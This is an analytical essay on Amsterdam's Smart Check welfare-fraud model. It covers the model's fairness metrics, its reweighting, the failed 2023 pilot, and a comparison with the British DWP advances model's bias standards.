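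According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. First, staff who might have been biased had labelled the cases, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Second, more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

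The results for the first model show why the choice of measure mattered:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | 1.10 |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

A flag was slightly more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, so an auditor who checked only precision would have seen no bias against them. By all the other measures, the model placed a heavier burden on them. The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating, which explains part of the difference.

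Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. That was a reasonable standard for a model that sends people to investigators, but a fairly lenient one. The gap between groups looks smaller when measured by the false positive share than by the false positive rate, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants in the data were free of errors. If the city had made the shares exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have been about 31% more likely to be investigated than a Dutch one.

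The city compared the model with its caseworkers, which few organisations do before using a model. The model wrongly flagged men more often than women, and people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. Caseworkers did the opposite in both cases. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst under the model, which was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag them as applicants with a Western nationality.

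To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom were. The developers could count each of those 40 as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83. They would then count each of the remaining Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, so that half of each group appeared worth investigating. A model trained on these weighted records is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

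Reweighting nearly removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between parents and other people, which the city had not checked. In internal tests, the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, said that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and chose cases better than staff.

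Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes opposition from the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city. The group persuaded the city to remove age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

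### The pilot that reversed the bias

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

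Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. This is likely, because applications worth investigating were much rarer in the pilot than in the training data. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. At rates of 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

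The project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that an algorithm with an enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision to accept a biased process.

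### Whether reducing one bias must increase another

Lighthouse Reports draws too strong a lesson from the reweighting when it claims that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. It says mathematics guarantees this if groups differ in how often they are worth investigating. The impossibility theorem rules out equality on all these measures at once, but the gaps between groups can still shrink on all of them together.

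A small change to Amsterdam's own figures shows this. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants with the same base rates as before, 47% and 60%. With better records, the model correctly flags 250 Dutch and 360 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flags 60 and 75:

| Gap between the groups, in points | First model | With better records |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 12.5 |
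| Precision | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.3 |

Every gap shrinks, and the model makes fewer mistakes of each kind in both groups. Even without better records, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would usually narrow three of these gaps, because the selection rate and both false positive measures were higher for them. Amsterdam's reweighting did widen the gap in precision and the gap for parents, but those were effects of one correction and were not mathematically inevitable. This matters because a developer who believes that every correction just moves the bias elsewhere has no reason to look for a better one.

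### Each model judged by the other's standard

The British gap looks serious by Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, which is the share of a group that the model wrongly flags. The British model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags are wrong at least as often for them, so their false positive share is at least 2.27 times as high. The ratio for Amsterdam's first model was 1.29, and the city thought that bad enough to need correcting.

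Amsterdam's first model would have passed the British test. It flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.53 times as often as Dutch ones, and those flags were correct 1.10 times as often. Both ratios are above 1, which DWP counts as a good outcome. The pilot's ratio of 1.22 for women would not have counted as notable, because it is below DWP's limit of 1.25.

Different stakes could justify different standards. A home visit from an investigator is worse than sending extra documents and waiting a day, so Amsterdam had reason to accept less inequality than DWP. But that argument supports a higher tolerance in Britain, not a test that couples can pass when nearly all of their referrals may be wrong. Taking both models through the steps gives a clearer comparison:

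| Step | British advances model | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Both ratios above 1 or both below 1, which is a poor test | Equal false positive shares, which fits the burden |
| Size | False positive share at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals | 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch applicants at first, and 1.22 times as high for women in the pilot |
| Cause | Unknown, though the model uses age and learns from past decisions | Unrepresentative training data and subjective labels, but no clear reason for the reversal |
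| Comparison | 2.9 times as good as random checks | No better than caseworkers, who were also biased |
| Harm | Extra evidence and usually a day's delay, for people who need money quickly | Intrusive investigations and delayed payments |
| Law | DWP would have to show that the gaps by nationality and age are proportionate | The city would struggle to justify a disadvantage from a model that brought no benefit |
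| Correction | Retraining | Reweighting, which worked in tests but not in the pilot |
| Who decided | The department that runs the model | An elected official, after the city had overruled the Participation Council |
| Judgment | A problematic bias, but the model may be worth keeping while DWP corrects it | A problematic bias in a model that did not work, so the city was right to stop |

The strongest reason for judging the two models differently is that the British model appears to find fraud better than the alternatives, and Amsterdam's Smart Check did not. If Smart Check had found many more errors with fewer investigations, a 22% gap between women and men might have been a reason to improve it instead of ending it. Little would justify the British model's extra checks on foreign nationals and older people if it turned out to cost more than it saved.

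DWP should therefore have set conditions for keeping the model. It could have set a date for the retraining and a limit on the gap in wrongful referrals afterwards, and promised to switch the model off if the new version exceeded that limit. It should also publish the rates behind its ratios, including how many honest people in each group it checks. Amsterdam still needs to check its caseworkers for bias, since they continue to choose whom to investigate. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.
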